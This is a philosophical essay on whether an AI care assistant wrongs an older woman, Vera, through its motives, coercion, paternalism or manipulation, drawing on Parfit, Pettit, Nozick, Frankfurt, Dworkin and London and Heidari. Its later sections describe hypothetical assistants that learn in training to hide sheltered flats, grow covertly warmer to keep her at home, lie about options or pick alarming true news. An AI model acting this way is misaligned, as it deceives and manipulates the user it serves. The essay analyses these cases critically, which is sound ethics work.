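Derek Parfit makes the point with an extreme case in *On What Matters* (2011). A gangster sees other people as mere tools and would hurt them whenever he stood to gain. He buys a cup of coffee, though he would steal it if that were worth the trouble. Parfit thinks the gangster's attitude is badly wrong but his buying the coffee is not. If the gangster's attitude does not make his action wrong, neither does the vendor's, which is much less objectionable.

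The meaning of an act still matters. Suppose Vera's son, rather than the vendor, were paid for every month she stayed at home, and he visited her as often and as cheerfully as before. His visits would be as permissible as ever, but if Vera found out about the money, it would probably hurt her and change how she thought of him. It would hardly surprise her to learn that the vendor makes a profit. What a reason means to someone depends on the relationship. An assistant that talks like a friend may lead Vera to expect a friend's reasons, and then the vendor's real reasons could shock her.

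Scanlon says "usually" because he allows exceptions. Someone's reasons can affect whether their conduct is permissible when that conduct depends on giving others a false impression of those reasons. The vendor that posed as a charity is an example, and here Scanlon and the Kantians agree.

On an ordinary day, then, the vendor's reason doesn't seem to make version C wrong, provided that Vera knows about the fee. But this conclusion is less general than Parfit's example suggests. The coffee seller doesn't depend on the gangster, and his interests are unlikely to change in the minute it takes him to buy a cup. If she left him in charge of the café for ten years, she would have good reason to worry about his attitude. Vera's position is more like that, because she may rely on the assistant for the rest of her life. Over that time she will probably become weaker, her wishes may change and the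 vendor may find a more profitable line of business. The vendor's reason is some of the best evidence she has of what it will do then. Scanlon can accept this, because he thinks that intentions often matter for what they predict.

### What the helper would do in other circumstances

For Philip Pettit, what a helper would do in other circumstances is part of what makes his help an instance of care or respect. According to the *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on his 2015 book, *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Pettit distinguishes "rich" goods from "thin" ones. Truth-telling is a thin good, which even a liar provides when the truth suits him. The corresponding rich good is honesty, which requires telling the truth robustly, meaning across a range of possible situations. Similarly, friendship is the robust provision of favour, and respect is the robust provision of restraint, or non-interference.

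Love has this structure too. Ferguson (2018), in *On Love's Robustness*, explains that for Pettit the thin benefit in love is care. Someone gives another person the good of love if he provides care and would also do so in a suitable range of other situations, including ones where caring would be inconvenient. That range need not include every situation. A man can be Vera's friend even if he would stop helping her if she burgled his mother's home.

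A robust benefit isn't the same as one that a person can confidently expect. Pettit's own summary of the book, *Restating the claims*, draws this distinction, and a calculation with invented numbers shows why it matters. Suppose there is a 97% chance that things go on as they are, a 2% chance that Vera comes to prefer sheltered housing and a 1% chance that the vendor's fee stops depending on her staying. Write b(s) = 1 if the helper does what is good for Vera in situation s, and b(s) = 0 if it doesn't. The expected benefit weights each situation by its probability p(s):

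expected benefit = Σ p(s) × b(s)

In version A, the helper would do what is good for Vera in all three situations, so the expected benefit is 1. In version C, if the fee is the vendor's only reason, the vendor would do what is good for her only if things went on as they are, so the expected benefit is 0.97. If that situation had a probability of 99.9%, the expected benefit in version C would be 0.999, almost the same as in version A. Vera would be safer, but the vendor would care about her no more than before, and the benefit would be no more robust because the vendor would still fail her in the other two situations.

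The range must include only situations where the helper can still help. A friend doesn't care less about Vera because his car won't start, and a power cut doesn't count against an assistant built for her sake.

The table applies this idea to the first three versions of Vera's case. It assumes that each helper acts only for the reason given in the story and that Vera knows what she wants.

| What changes | A: for her sake | B: for her son's peace of mind | C: for the fee |
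|---|---|---|---|
| Vera comes to prefer sheltered housing | helps her move | helps her move if her son thinks it is as safe | has a reason to keep her at home |
| The flat becomes riskier, but she still wants to stay | helps her stay and tells her about the risk | presses her to move | helps her stay, with no reason to mention the risk |
| The fee stops depending on her staying | goes on helping | goes on helping | loses interest |

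The three columns would be identical before any of these changes. After them, the vendor doesn't always do worst. When the flat becomes riskier, the vendor still does what Vera wants, even though her son loves her and the vendor doesn't. No single change is enough to show whether a helper is acting for her sake.

Vera's son might object that he would always change course if her good required it. He is right if her good means her safety, which is how he understands it. So anyone who asks what a helper would do must also say whose view of the user's good counts. If Vera's own view counts, London and Heidari's valuation v is a natural way to represent it, and her son then follows her good only when she puts safety first.

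Something similar appears in the other arguments. The gangster pays for his coffee but would steal it if that were worth the trouble. Bratman imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger keeps pace beside them. The stranger may be looking for ways to thwart one of them, but as long as he finds none, a passer-by could mistake him for a third friend. He differs from a companion partly because he would get in the way if he could, and wouldn't help if one of the friends needed it.

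Pettit and Parfit can agree about the gangster's act. On Pettit's account, the seller receives the thin benefit of payment but not the rich good of respect. This doesn't mean the gangster did wrong by paying. Version C can be read the same way. Vera gets the reminders, the groceries and the phone calls, and nobody has wronged her, but she lacks the good of having someone who would keep helping her even if they no longer gained from it. This explains why version A could be better for her than version C even on a day when both assistants do the same things.

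### Asking the question of a machine

The tracking test is whether the helper would change course if the user's good came to require something else. This is easier to test in a program than motive, because a program may not have motives at all. For example, a developer could simulate a week in which a sheltered flat comes free and Vera has said that she is lonely, and then see whether the assistant mentions the flat. The developer doesn't first have to decide whether the assistant cares about her.

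Like the tracking test, the definition of intention by Ward and colleagues relies on imagined circumstances, but it varies whether an outcome is guaranteed, while the tracking test varies what is good for Vera. The tracking test can be used even when nobody can say what a system is trying to achieve, as long as someone can say what would be good for Vera and observe what the system does.

Whether an assistant passes depends largely on its goal. Chai and Railton describe today's AI agents as mostly taking their end goals from the humans operating them and choosing only subgoals and plans themselves. If the end goal is to keep Vera at home, the assistant can find cleverer ways to keep her there, but it has no reason to stop when home no longer suits her. To pass, an assistant would need a broader end goal, such as helping her live as she thinks best, with living at home as only one means to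 it. On an ordinary day, it could send exactly the same reminders as the first assistant.

The vendor's dispositions matter too. An assistant might be disposed to help Vera move, while the vendor is disposed to reprogram it as soon as it does. Vera needs to know what the two would do together, because the vendor's decisions determine how long the assistant's good disposition lasts.

### What the translation leaves out

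Asking about a helper's behaviour instead of its motives has a drawback, because someone can do the right thing in every relevant situation for the wrong reason. Suppose Vera's council pays the vendor according to how well she rates her own life each month, wherever she lives. The vendor would now gladly help her move. We could distinguish it from a helper who cares about her by asking what it would do if the council stopped paying, but the law might then oblige it to continue the service. Each safeguard makes the vendor behave more like a devoted friend, even though it is still motivated by money.

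If a contract and a law make the vendor help Vera in every situation she is likely to face, she has little to fear from its motives. But she might still want someone to care about her, which no arrangement of payments can provide.

Pettit would not regard such a vendor as caring for her either. According to the summary of his Oxford lecture *Making Good 1*, the good of loyalty or honesty comes from a person's virtuous dispositions as well as from what he does. It therefore matters to Pettit why the help would continue. The tracking test uses the range of situations from his account but covers only behaviour, without requiring virtue. It can therefore be applied to machines, but passing it does not show that a system cares about or respects anyone.

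Ferguson thinks that even Pettit's full account confuses love as a disposition with love as an action, and that robust care is neither necessary nor sufficient for love. He proposes that whether an act is an act of love depends on the reasons that motivate it. Suppose a man sees Vera stumble on the stairs and helps her up out of sympathy, but would have walked past if he had been late for his train. His help isn't robust, but it seems strange to deny that he acted out of kindness. A test of what he would do in other circumstances would group him with people who help only when it suits them.

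This objection has more force for people than for assistants. When someone is kind to Vera on the stairs, she can be grateful for that one act, whatever he would have done on another day. If an assistant has no motives, a behavioural test can't miss the kindness behind a single reminder, because there is none. The remaining questions are how the assistant would behave in other circumstances and why its makers built it that way. The first can be tested, and one can try to answer the second, like other questions about people, by looking at what the makers say, how they earn their money and what they have done before.

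One can also doubt that robustness makes help more valuable. *Restating the claims* describes Pettit's book as trying to explain why these goods require robust benefits and not just expected ones. *Consequentialism and Robust Goods* (2019) argues that his theory of value has very implausible implications. Suppose Vera lives in her flat until she dies at 93, always wanting to be there, and the vendor's interests never conflict with hers. Her helper would have failed her in situations that never arose. Pettit's view implies that she went without something good for all those years, while a sceptic would say that she was lucky and lost nothing. But at 78 Vera can't know that she will be lucky, so even the sceptic should agree that she has good reason to prefer the helper in version A.

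## Coercion towards a goal the person already has

In version C the vendor earns a fee for every month that Vera stays at home, but so far it has done nothing to her. Suppose it worries that she will move into sheltered housing, and tells her that if she does, it will send her new neighbours embarrassing recordings that the assistant made in her flat. Many good helpers work for money, but that doesn't excuse the vendor, because the objection is to the threat, whatever the reason behind it. Most people would call this coercion. Yet Vera was going to stay at home anyway, and it isn't obvious that anyone can coerce a person into doing what she already wants to do.

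### Nozick's conditions

Most recent philosophical work on coercion builds on a 1969 essay by Robert Nozick. In the simplified version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, one person coerces another into not doing something if and only if six conditions hold:

1. The coercer aims to keep the victim from choosing the action.
2. The coercer communicates a claim to the victim.
3. According to the claim, the coercer will respond to the action with a consequence that makes it less desirable to the victim than not acting.
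4. The victim finds the claim credible.
5. The victim does not do the action.
6. Part of the victim's reason for not doing it is to make the consequence less likely.

The action here is moving into sheltered housing. If Vera believes the vendor and stays where she is, the first five conditions hold, so whether the vendor has coerced her depends on the sixth. If she stays only because she loves her flat, the vendor hasn't coerced her. If fear of the recordings is part of her reason, the vendor has coerced her, even if her love of the flat would have been enough to keep her there. Showing that she would have stayed anyway therefore doesn't prove that the vendor didn't coerce her, because people can have two reasons for doing something, each sufficient on its own.

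Nozick's list leaves out physical force. Kiener, in *Coercion*, distinguishes physical coercion, such as imprisoning someone, from volitional coercion, which usually uses threats to get the victim to act. The assistant would be physically coercing Vera if it locked her front door on the day of the move. London and Heidari's definition covers both kinds.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

An ordinary sale also fits Nozick's third condition. A travel agent who provides holidays only to paying customers makes not paying less attractive, but nobody thinks he coerces them. Many philosophers therefore hold that threats coerce but offers don't. Unlike an offer, a threat leaves the recipient worse off than some baseline if she refuses.

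Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on how the outcome the recipient would like less compares with the baseline. A robber's victim would be hurt for keeping her purse, which is worse than what normally happens to people who keep their purses, so the robber is making a threat. The travel agent's customer would go without a free holiday, which is normal, so the agent is making an offer. The wording alone doesn't determine which it is, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, "your money or your life" is a threat from a robber but might be a life-saving offer from a drug company.

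Nozick took the baseline to be the normal or expected course of events. One of his own examples shows that this is ambiguous. A slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave carries out a task. This is an offer if the baseline is what usually happens, because a slave who refuses will be no worse off than on any other day. It is a threat if the baseline is what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him at all. Kiener calls these the statistical and the moral baselines. When they conflict, Nozick uses whichever the recipient would prefer, and the slave would prefer the moral baseline, under which he is not beaten.

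Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) sets two tests for coercion. The first uses a moral baseline. Refusing must leave the person worse off than she ought to be, usually because the coercer would violate her rights. The second is that she must have no reasonable choice but to give in, which excludes trivial threats. In an example from Kiener, a killer could not excuse himself by saying that someone had threatened to trample his flowers.

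Now suppose the vendor tells Vera that it will switch off the assistant unless she lets it sell the data her sensors record. Whether this is a threat depends on her situation as well as on the baseline.

| Vera's situation | Judged by what would normally happen | Judged by what she is entitled to |
|---|---|---|
| She is about to buy the assistant | offer | offer |
| She has had it for two years, and the vendor may end the contract in any month | threat | offer |
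| Her contract promises another year on the old terms | threat | threat |
| The vendor keeps switching it off in breach of contract, and will stop if she shares her data | offer | threat |

The rolling contract in the second row is probably the most realistic case, and the baselines give different answers for it. Nozick would call the proposal a threat, because Vera would prefer the baseline on which her service continues. Wertheimer would call it an offer. A course handout, *Coercion* (2026), reports an objection by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that supports Wertheimer. A merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a poorer offer. By the same reasoning, the vendor is only making Vera a poorer offer when it raises its price and asks for part of it in data.

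Relying on preferences can also misclassify ordinary business as coercion. Michael Gorr suggested that the recipient's preferences should fix the baseline in every case, not only when the other baselines conflict. Under that rule, a power company would be coercing customers when it cuts them off for not paying, because most people would prefer free electricity.

The moral baseline also has a drawback, because nobody can use it to find out what users are owed. The proposal in the second row is a threat if Vera has a right to keep her recordings private without losing care she depends on, but someone who denies that she has this right will see only an offer. According to Kiener, critics also point out that a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" seems to coerce the gunman, even if the order is legitimate. Wertheimer can accept some of this, since he thinks different baselines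 suit different questions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*. For the question of whether the vendor has wronged Vera, the right baseline seems to be what she is entitled to.

Even if Vera has no right to the service, there are two ways to argue that the vendor is coercing her. Some philosophers object to tying a permissible act to an improper demand, as blackmailers do. It is permissible to report a crime to the police, but not to threaten to report it unless the criminal enrols in a medical trial. Perhaps the vendor, similarly, may end the contract but may not threaten to end it to obtain recordings of her private life. Zimmerman, whose view Kiener also describes, thinks that an offer can coerce if the person making it keeps the other from getting something better. His example is someone who offers a badly paid job while preventing the applicant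 from finding work elsewhere. The vendor would be doing something similar if it stored Vera's prescriptions and contacts in a form that no other assistant could read.

Ransomware, software that locks someone's files until he pays, is one of London and Heidari's examples of coercion and has the same structure as the slave case. By the moral baseline, the attacker's proposal to release the files for money is a threat, because the victim is entitled to his files and the attacker locked them. The proposal looks like an offer because it improves on what the victim can expect once the files are locked.

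London and Heidari's other example is a service that people can't avoid. As job vacancies move online, a firm that controls access to them could demand more and more personal information from applicants, which London and Heidari say could exert coercive force. This case is less clear-cut than ransomware, because their definition requires that a coercer lack an independent right to impose the restriction. Applicants may have no reasonable choice but to comply, but that satisfies only Wertheimer's second test. The first test requires that job seekers have a claim to see the vacancies without handing over such information.

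### When the threat makes no difference

In Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), a man named Jones decides for his own reasons to do something. Someone then threatens him with a very harsh penalty unless he does it, and Jones does it. Frankfurt describes several versions of the story and thinks Jones's responsibility depends on the part the threat played.

- A stubborn Jones always does what he has decided to do, whatever it costs him. He would have ignored the threat if it had gone against his decision. For Frankfurt, this is not coercion at all.
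- A frightened Jones panics and forgets that he had already decided. He acts from fear alone, so the threat has coerced him, and he is not responsible for the act.
- A reasonable Jones takes the threat seriously and would have given in to it. But he has already made up his mind, and he acts only on his original reasons.

The reasonable Jones is the hardest to classify. He faced a threat that he would not have resisted, but the threat doesn't explain anything he did. Frankfurt is inclined to say that the threat didn't coerce him, which agrees with Nozick's sixth condition, though Frankfurt admits his intuitions are unclear. He is more confident that Jones remains fully responsible, since Jones acted just as he would have without the threat.

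Vera could react in any of these ways. If she panics, as the frightened Jones does, she forgets why she wanted to stay and thinks only about the recordings. In that case the vendor has coerced her into staying in a flat she loves. So sharing someone's goal doesn't rule out coercing them towards it.

If she reacts like the reasonable Jones, it is harder to say what the vendor has done wrong. According to Kiener, most theorists think an attempt counts as coercion only if it succeeds. If a man believes a robber's gun is fake and hands over his money out of pity, the robber hasn't coerced him. Others, such as Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique for controlling people, which someone can use whether or not it works.

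Nozick's account is "coercee-focused", in the terms of *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, because it explains coercion by how the victim's situation changes. That makes sense for deciding whether to excuse the victim, but less sense for judging the coercer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether an attempt at coercion succeeds may depend on the victim's mood. The vendor sends Vera the same message for the same purpose whether or not she is in a mood to be frightened by it.

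The vendor may therefore have wronged Vera even if, as Frankfurt's account implies, staying was her own decision. According to Kiener, Mitchell Berman argues that whether coercion succeeds matters when we ask whether to blame the victim for what she did, but not when we ask whether someone wrongfully interfered with her.

Consent is harder to judge. Suppose Vera renewed her contract in the week of the threat. If she signed for her own reasons, the threat didn't produce her agreement, and in principle the agreement could be valid. But Frankfurt notes that it would be hard for anyone to know which motive someone like Jones acted on, or whether he acted on both. Vera may not know her own motive either. Since the vendor created this doubt, it would be unfair to let the vendor benefit from it, and a cautious court would treat the contract as void.

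A threat can wrong someone even when it changes nothing she does, partly because it changes what would happen if she did something else. Vera can no longer change her mind without a penalty, even if her best friend moves into the sheltered housing next spring. She also has to live with a microphone in her kitchen that belongs to a company willing to humiliate her. If the vendor's message had gone to her spam folder unread, she would have been spared that worry, and it would be less clear that the vendor had wronged her rather than only tried to.

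### Threats in the formal model

London and Heidari define coercion in two ways, which they present as equivalent. In the first, the coercer brings someone to choose from a restricted set of options, so the coercion has to succeed. In the second, he threatens to replace her option set Q with a set Q′ that she regards as worse on some dimension, without having a right to do so, and an attempt is enough. Their Condition 2 is closer to the second definition, because it concerns the options a person has before she chooses. A threat that makes one of Vera's best options worse can therefore violate the condition even if she defies the threat.

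Suppose that Vera's son has rented out his spare room, leaving her only home and sheltered housing. As before, home scores (6, 3) and sheltered housing (3, 7) for independence and company, and both belong to M, the set of her best options. The vendor's threat cuts sheltered housing to (3, 2), because she would have few friends among neighbours who had heard the recordings. Home scores only 3 for company, so no remaining option is at least as good on both counts as sheltered housing's original (3, 7). The threat therefore violates Condition 2.

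Now suppose the sheltered housing was never very sociable and scored (3, 3) before the threat. Home is equally good for company and better for independence, so it is the only option in M. The same threat cuts sheltered housing to (3, 0). Home is still available at (6, 3), so Condition 2 holds. Condition 1 also holds if Vera can meet her basic needs at home.

More generally, if sheltered housing scores (3, k), it belongs to M exactly when k is greater than 3. A threat that lowers k violates Condition 2 if k starts above 3, but not if k starts at 3 or below, however far the threat lowers it. The vendor may say the same thing for the same reason in both cases, but the verdict depends on how sociable Vera expects sheltered housing to be, even though she may never want to live there.

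This is consistent with London and Heidari's account, because their conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a threat can satisfy both and still be wrong. The vendor's threat can also still be coercion by their definition, since it makes one of Vera's options worse and the vendor has no right to do that. They claim only that a threat against someone's best options will "almost always" violate Condition 2, and one can show why threats that work usually violate it.

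Suppose a threat deters someone from an option she would otherwise have chosen based on her considered values. That option must have been in M, because she wouldn't have chosen an option that another one beat. The threat has made it worse. Any replacement at least as good as the original option on every dimension would have to tie with it exactly. So, apart from ties, a threat that changes the choice of someone who follows her considered values violates Condition 2.

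That argument doesn't cover threats that don't change the person's choice, or people who are too frightened to consult their values. The next table compares Condition 2 with Nozick's account, assuming Vera believes the threat and stays.

| Company score of sheltered housing | Why Vera stays | Coercion on Nozick's account? | Violates Condition 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | she fears the recordings | yes | yes |
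| 7 | she had already chosen home, and acts on that | no | yes |
| 3 | she panics and forgets her own reasons | yes | no |
| 3 | home is better, and she acts on that | no | no |

In the second row, the vendor wrongs Vera under Condition 2 but doesn't coerce her on Nozick's account. She had two good options, and the vendor spoiled the one she didn't want. The third row is a bigger problem for London and Heidari, because the vendor shares Vera's goal and successfully coerces her towards it without violating either of their conditions. The exception to "almost always" therefore arises when the coercer pushes someone towards what was already her single best option, not whenever the two share a goal.

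Such a threat could even count as part of assistance under Definition 5, which covers help with a person's life plan. Suppose the vendor installs the assistant and makes the threat on the same day, when sheltered housing scores (3, 3). Living at home with the assistant scores (8, 4), which is better than the (6, 3) she had before, so the day's events together count as assistance. As with the free trial, the result would change if the two steps counted as separate interactions.

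The starting point of the comparison also matters. Before the slave owner makes his proposal, every option open to the slave includes a beating, and afterwards one doesn't. If the slave loses nothing he cares about by doing the task, his options have improved, and Definition 5 classes the proposal as assistance. The same goes for ransomware if the comparison begins after the attacker has locked the files. London and Heidari avoid this result for ransomware by comparing the victim's options with those he had before the attack. That is sensible, but it requires a judgment about which starting point is fair, as choosing a baseline does.

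Bluffs are another exception. An earlier handout from the same course, *Coercion* (2026), includes Nozick's point that a successful bluff coerces someone even though she was in fact free to act. If the vendor has no recordings, nothing would happen to Vera in sheltered housing, so it would still offer her (3, 7) and Q would be unchanged. London and Heidari could answer that they treat information as a resource, so a false belief reduces what she can do. But then any change in the model would be due to the lie, not the threat.

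### Coercion through a system's limits

An AI system can also restrict people without threatening them, by refusing to do certain things. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether developers can coerce users this way. One of their examples is a personal assistant that won't buy meat because its built-in rules forbid it. They argue that if this is coercion, the primary coercer is whoever sets the rules, and the assistant is only the means. They compare it to an abusive relationship in which one partner limits what the other can do with her bank account.

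A self-driving car that won't exceed a certain speed doesn't meet Nozick's conditions for coercion, because nobody announces a penalty. The car makes its passenger travel more slowly, which is closer to physical force than to a threat. Steingrüber and Baum use a wider notion, on which coercive power restricts people's freedom to act as they desire.

They don't claim to have proved that such limits can coerce. Even if the limits can, whether a particular one does depends on the alternatives. Someone who can easily buy meat herself, or use another assistant, is no more coerced than the customer of a vegan supermarket. It would be different if everyone had to shop through this one assistant. Condition 2 gives similar results, since it permits closing off an option if an equally good one remains.

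The comparison with the bank account is weaker than it looks, because the abused partner is entitled to her own money, whereas a user has no obvious right to a particular company's help with buying meat. If the user can still buy meat without the assistant, as she could before she got it, its refusal has taken nothing from her. The comparison becomes convincing once the assistant has replaced the shops, because the developer's rule then stops her from doing something she could do before.

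Steingrüber and Baum ask about rules that users don't endorse. A vegetarian who never wants to buy meat is in a different position, which resembles another of Frankfurt's cases. Black wants Jones to do something and will make him do it, but only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides on his own to do what Black wants, so Black never acts. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is exactly as responsible as if Black had not been there. In a footnote, he adds that the example would work equally well with a machine programmed to do what Black does.

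The assistant is such a machine for the vegetarian. It would refuse to buy her meat, but she never asks. Since nobody has threatened her and she does nothing because of the rule, "coercion" seems the wrong word, even if the assistant is her only way to shop. If she has a complaint, it is about the developer's power over her, which is a matter of domination. A meat eater in the same position could reasonably complain of coercion.

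Developers don't choose all of a system's limits. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies influence on users that designers never intended. It suggests that a search engine or other recommender could have coercive power over people who rely on it, if it hides some results to serve its own objectives. This fits a definition the paper takes from Wood, that coercion leaves someone only one acceptable choice, but it fits less well with the paper's own distinction between coercion, which the victim is aware of, and manipulation, which is covert. A user who doesn't know that results are missing isn't aware of any pressure, so hiding them looks more like deception.

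Such cases may also lack a coercer. Suppose that Vera's assistant learned during training to leave sheltered flats out of its search results, because users who saw them sometimes cancelled. Nobody at the vendor decided on this, so nobody there meets Nozick's first condition, that the coercer aims to prevent the action. Nobody set a rule either, so Steingrüber and Baum's primary coercer is also missing. The vendor can still be at fault. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for the safety of their systems even when these behave unpredictably. Once the vendor discovers the omission and decides to keep it, the omission becomes the vendor's own policy.

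Some coercive limits may be justified. London and Heidari allow that prison officers may coerce inmates if the prison is just, and a car that obeys the speed limit seems easy to defend. One proposal for more controversial rules is to let the people affected decide, but Steingrüber and Baum see two difficulties. The voting or discussion needs its own rules, which some people may reasonably reject. People who disagree deeply may also agree on so little that someone else would have to write most of the system's rules, which brings back the original problem.

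They also suggest making sure several assistants with different rules are available for every purpose, so that nobody has to depend on one. This would help the meat eater, who could switch to another assistant tomorrow, but it would help Vera less if her prescriptions, contacts and two years of habits were tied to the device she already has.

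## Paternalism, deception and exploitation under a shared goal

A helper can wrong someone without threatening her. In version B of Vera's case, Vera and her son both want her to keep living at home. Suppose he puts sensors in every room that report her movements to his phone. He makes no threats and hides nothing. He believes a bad fall is what is most likely to force her out of the flat, so he thinks the sensors serve their shared goal. Vera hates them because she values her privacy more than her safety.

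### Interfering for someone's own good

In *Paternalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002), Gerald Dworkin suggests that one person treats another paternalistically if he interferes with her liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because he thinks this will make her better off or promote her interests or values. If the son watches his mother partly so that he can stop worrying at night, he doesn't strictly fit this definition, though Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strict. The mixed motive wouldn't make the watching easier to justify, since his own comfort is a weaker reason for it than hers.

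London and Heidari adapt a case from the philosopher Alan Goldman to show when paternalism is justified. Joe and Ida are talking on a subway platform, and Joe knows that Ida wants the A train uptown. She is so absorbed in the conversation that she says goodbye and jumps on the downtown train when it arrives. Joe follows her, grabs her hand and drags her off. She is upset until he points out that it was the wrong train.

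On this account, Joe's interference is justified if four conditions hold, of which London and Heidari took all but the last from Goldman:

- Joe knows what Ida would choose if she made a well-informed, considered choice by her own values.
- Ida is unaware of some fact that would lead her to choose it.
- In the circumstances, Joe can't tell her this fact and let her choose for herself.
- The burdens he imposes on her don't outweigh the risks of her missing out.

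Small changes to the story show why all four conditions have to hold. If Ida moved downtown last month and Joe hasn't heard, he has dragged her off the right train. If she read the sign and decided to visit her brother downtown, she has made no mistake for Joe to correct. If the doors stay open for a minute, he can tell her instead. And if he stops the whole train or injures her, sparing her a wasted journey doesn't justify what he did.

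Under these conditions, Joe is justified only if he knows what Ida would choose, but the corresponding failure on London and Heidari's list is misjudging it. A guess that happens to be right neither meets the condition nor counts as that failure. This gap matters for AI systems, which work from estimates of what people want. If an assistant overrode Vera once a day and was right about her considered wishes 95% of the time, it would override her wrongly about 18 times a year. London and Heidari expect such mistakes to be common, and they don't recommend building paternalistic systems.

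They also claim that unjustified paternalism violates Condition 2, which protects a person's best options, whenever it affects choices that matter to her life plan. This is true if Ida was deliberately going downtown to see her brother, because Joe has taken away the option she thought best. But the claim fails if Joe's act was unjustified only because he had time to speak to her instead. Even if Ida was on her way to an important interview uptown, she can still catch the A train and has lost only a ride she didn't want. Joe was wrong to decide for her when he didn't have to, but Condition 2 forbids this only if Ida's life plan gives weight to deciding for herself.

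### Means and ends

What Dworkin calls weak paternalism interferes only with people's means. His example is making someone wear a seat belt when she herself prefers safety to convenience. A strong paternalist would also interfere with people's ends. He might make a motorcyclist wear a helmet although she prefers the wind in her hair to being safer, on the grounds that her preference is irrational or mistaken. Goldman's conditions permit only weak paternalism, because under them Ida's own values determine what she is missing.

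A shared goal makes weak paternalism tempting. Vera already wants to live at home, so her son can say that he is only making sure she can, not telling her what to want. But a means to one of her ends can damage another. Vera likes her flat partly because nobody watches her there. Her son treated the sensors as only a means to her staying, so he overrode that other end without noticing.

Suppose Vera gives living at home without the sensors 8 for privacy and 4 for safety, and living there with them 3 for privacy and 8 for safety. If she has never settled how much privacy she would give up for safety, both options are among her best, and her son violates Condition 2 by removing one of them. If she has settled it, a single total can represent her values. Counting privacy double gives 20 without the sensors and 14 with them, so her son has taken away her best option. Counting safety double gives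 16 without them and 19 with them, so he has left her the option she would have chosen, and Condition 2 permits what he did.

Even then, he should have asked her. The sensors will be there for years, and he could have raised the subject on any evening. An assistant that talks to someone every day should likewise ask before doing most things for her, because it can nearly always tell her what she doesn't know. The exceptions are mainly emergencies, as in London and Heidari's example of a car that brakes automatically when its driver is distracted.

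Very brief interference may also be acceptable to find out whether someone knows what she is doing. Dworkin illustrates this with John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese, a "soft" paternalist would hold him back only until it is clear whether he knows about the damage. Similarly, Vera's assistant could keep the front door shut for a few seconds while it tells her about the ice on the step, then open it if she still wants to go out.

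Vera's son may reply that the sensors make his mother less likely to break a hip, so she is better off. This is partly a factual claim, but as Dworkin points out, it also depends on what a person's good includes. If being in charge of her own home is part of Vera's good, fewer falls may not make up for losing it. Kantians often go further and reject paternalism towards competent adults altogether, because it treats a person as a mere means to her own good.

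### Limits people set for themselves

London and Heidari also count some self-imposed limits as justified paternalism. Someone who knows he sends regrettable messages when drunk can install a program to stop him. Existing programs estimate how drunk he is by giving him simple but fiddly maths problems to solve. An older adult worried about fraud could similarly set up an assistant to cut off scam calls, or to block gift card purchases after a suspicious message.

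These cases don't fit Goldman's conditions well. The drunk man knows whom he is writing to and what he wants to say, so he isn't missing a fact. The block is justified because he asked for it while he was sober. On Dworkin's definition, the block may not be paternalism, depending on whether the consent he gave at six o'clock still counts when he objects at midnight.

London and Heidari think such limits are permissible because the person sets them herself to prevent specific behaviour she can foresee, and they restrict her only briefly and in a few ways. A 24-hour block on gift cards after a suspicious call fits this description. But suppose Vera tells the assistant never to mention sheltered housing again, because she only thinks about moving when she is lonely. Two years later, she is lonely most of the time. The drunk man will probably be glad of the block when he wakes up, whereas Vera's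 loneliness may be a good reason to move. If the assistant still follows her old instruction, it serves a goal she once set and makes that goal harder for her to reconsider. It would be better if the instruction expired after a few months unless she renewed it.

### Misleading someone towards what she wants

The son's sensors take away one of Vera's options. The assistant could also steer her while leaving every option in place. London and Heidari describe several ways to do this with information. The assistant could hide a sheltered flat from Vera, tell her that her savings won't cover the rent or that she is too frail to live there, or make the flat sound worse than it is.

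Hiding the flat can violate Condition 2, because information counts as a resource in the model and Vera can't move into a flat she has never heard of. Suppose instead that she knows about the flat, but the assistant falsely tells her that the residents keep to themselves. Sheltered housing would still really give her (3, 7) for independence and company, and home gives her (6, 3). But she now believes sheltered housing would give her (3, 2), so home seems better on both counts and she stays. As with a bluff, her options haven't changed, and neither have her considered values, which London and Heidari define as well-informed. Condition 2 therefore permits the lie, unless having a false belief about an option counts as losing it.

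Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a change in how choices are presented that predictably affects what people do, without forbidding any option or significantly changing the incentives. For example, an employer might enrol staff in a pension automatically and let them opt out, which raises savings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nudges of this kind concern means rather than ends, because they steer people towards goals they already have. Critics object that some nudges are manipulative even when the nudger has good intentions.

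Carroll and colleagues analyse manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions. Suppose training rewards Vera's assistant for every month she stays at home, and the assistant has become slightly warmer and more talkative whenever she mentions moving.

- Incentives. A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so raises its score in training. Here the small talk makes Vera more content with the flat, so she stays longer and the score goes up. A system may never learn to act on such an incentive, and it may also manipulate people without one, for example by imitating manipulative writing in its training data.
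- Intent. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends something if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect an objective. They don't claim that it has a mind. One possible test is whether it adapts to keep its influence. If Vera tired of the warmth but still laughed at jokes, would the assistant start telling more jokes?
- Covertness. This is the degree to which someone is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. If Vera knew about the small talk and was happy to go along with it, Carroll and colleagues would call it persuasion.
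- Harm. On one definition they discuss, an action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. This is hard to apply, because Vera's wishes would have changed somewhat anyway, and people disagree about which changes are bad.

When the assistant steers Vera towards something she wants, the incentive, the intent and the covertness can all be present without any obvious harm. She might well have stayed anyway and been happy. Carroll and colleagues don't treat harm as essential to manipulation. They allow that some manipulation may be beneficial, but add that it could still be harmful because it overrides the person's own deliberation.

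They also point out that people can manipulate others with true statements. Someone who doesn't want a friend to board a plane can tell her about recent crashes. On the morning Vera plans to visit the sheltered housing block round the corner, her assistant could read her an accurate news report about a fire in another block 200 miles away.

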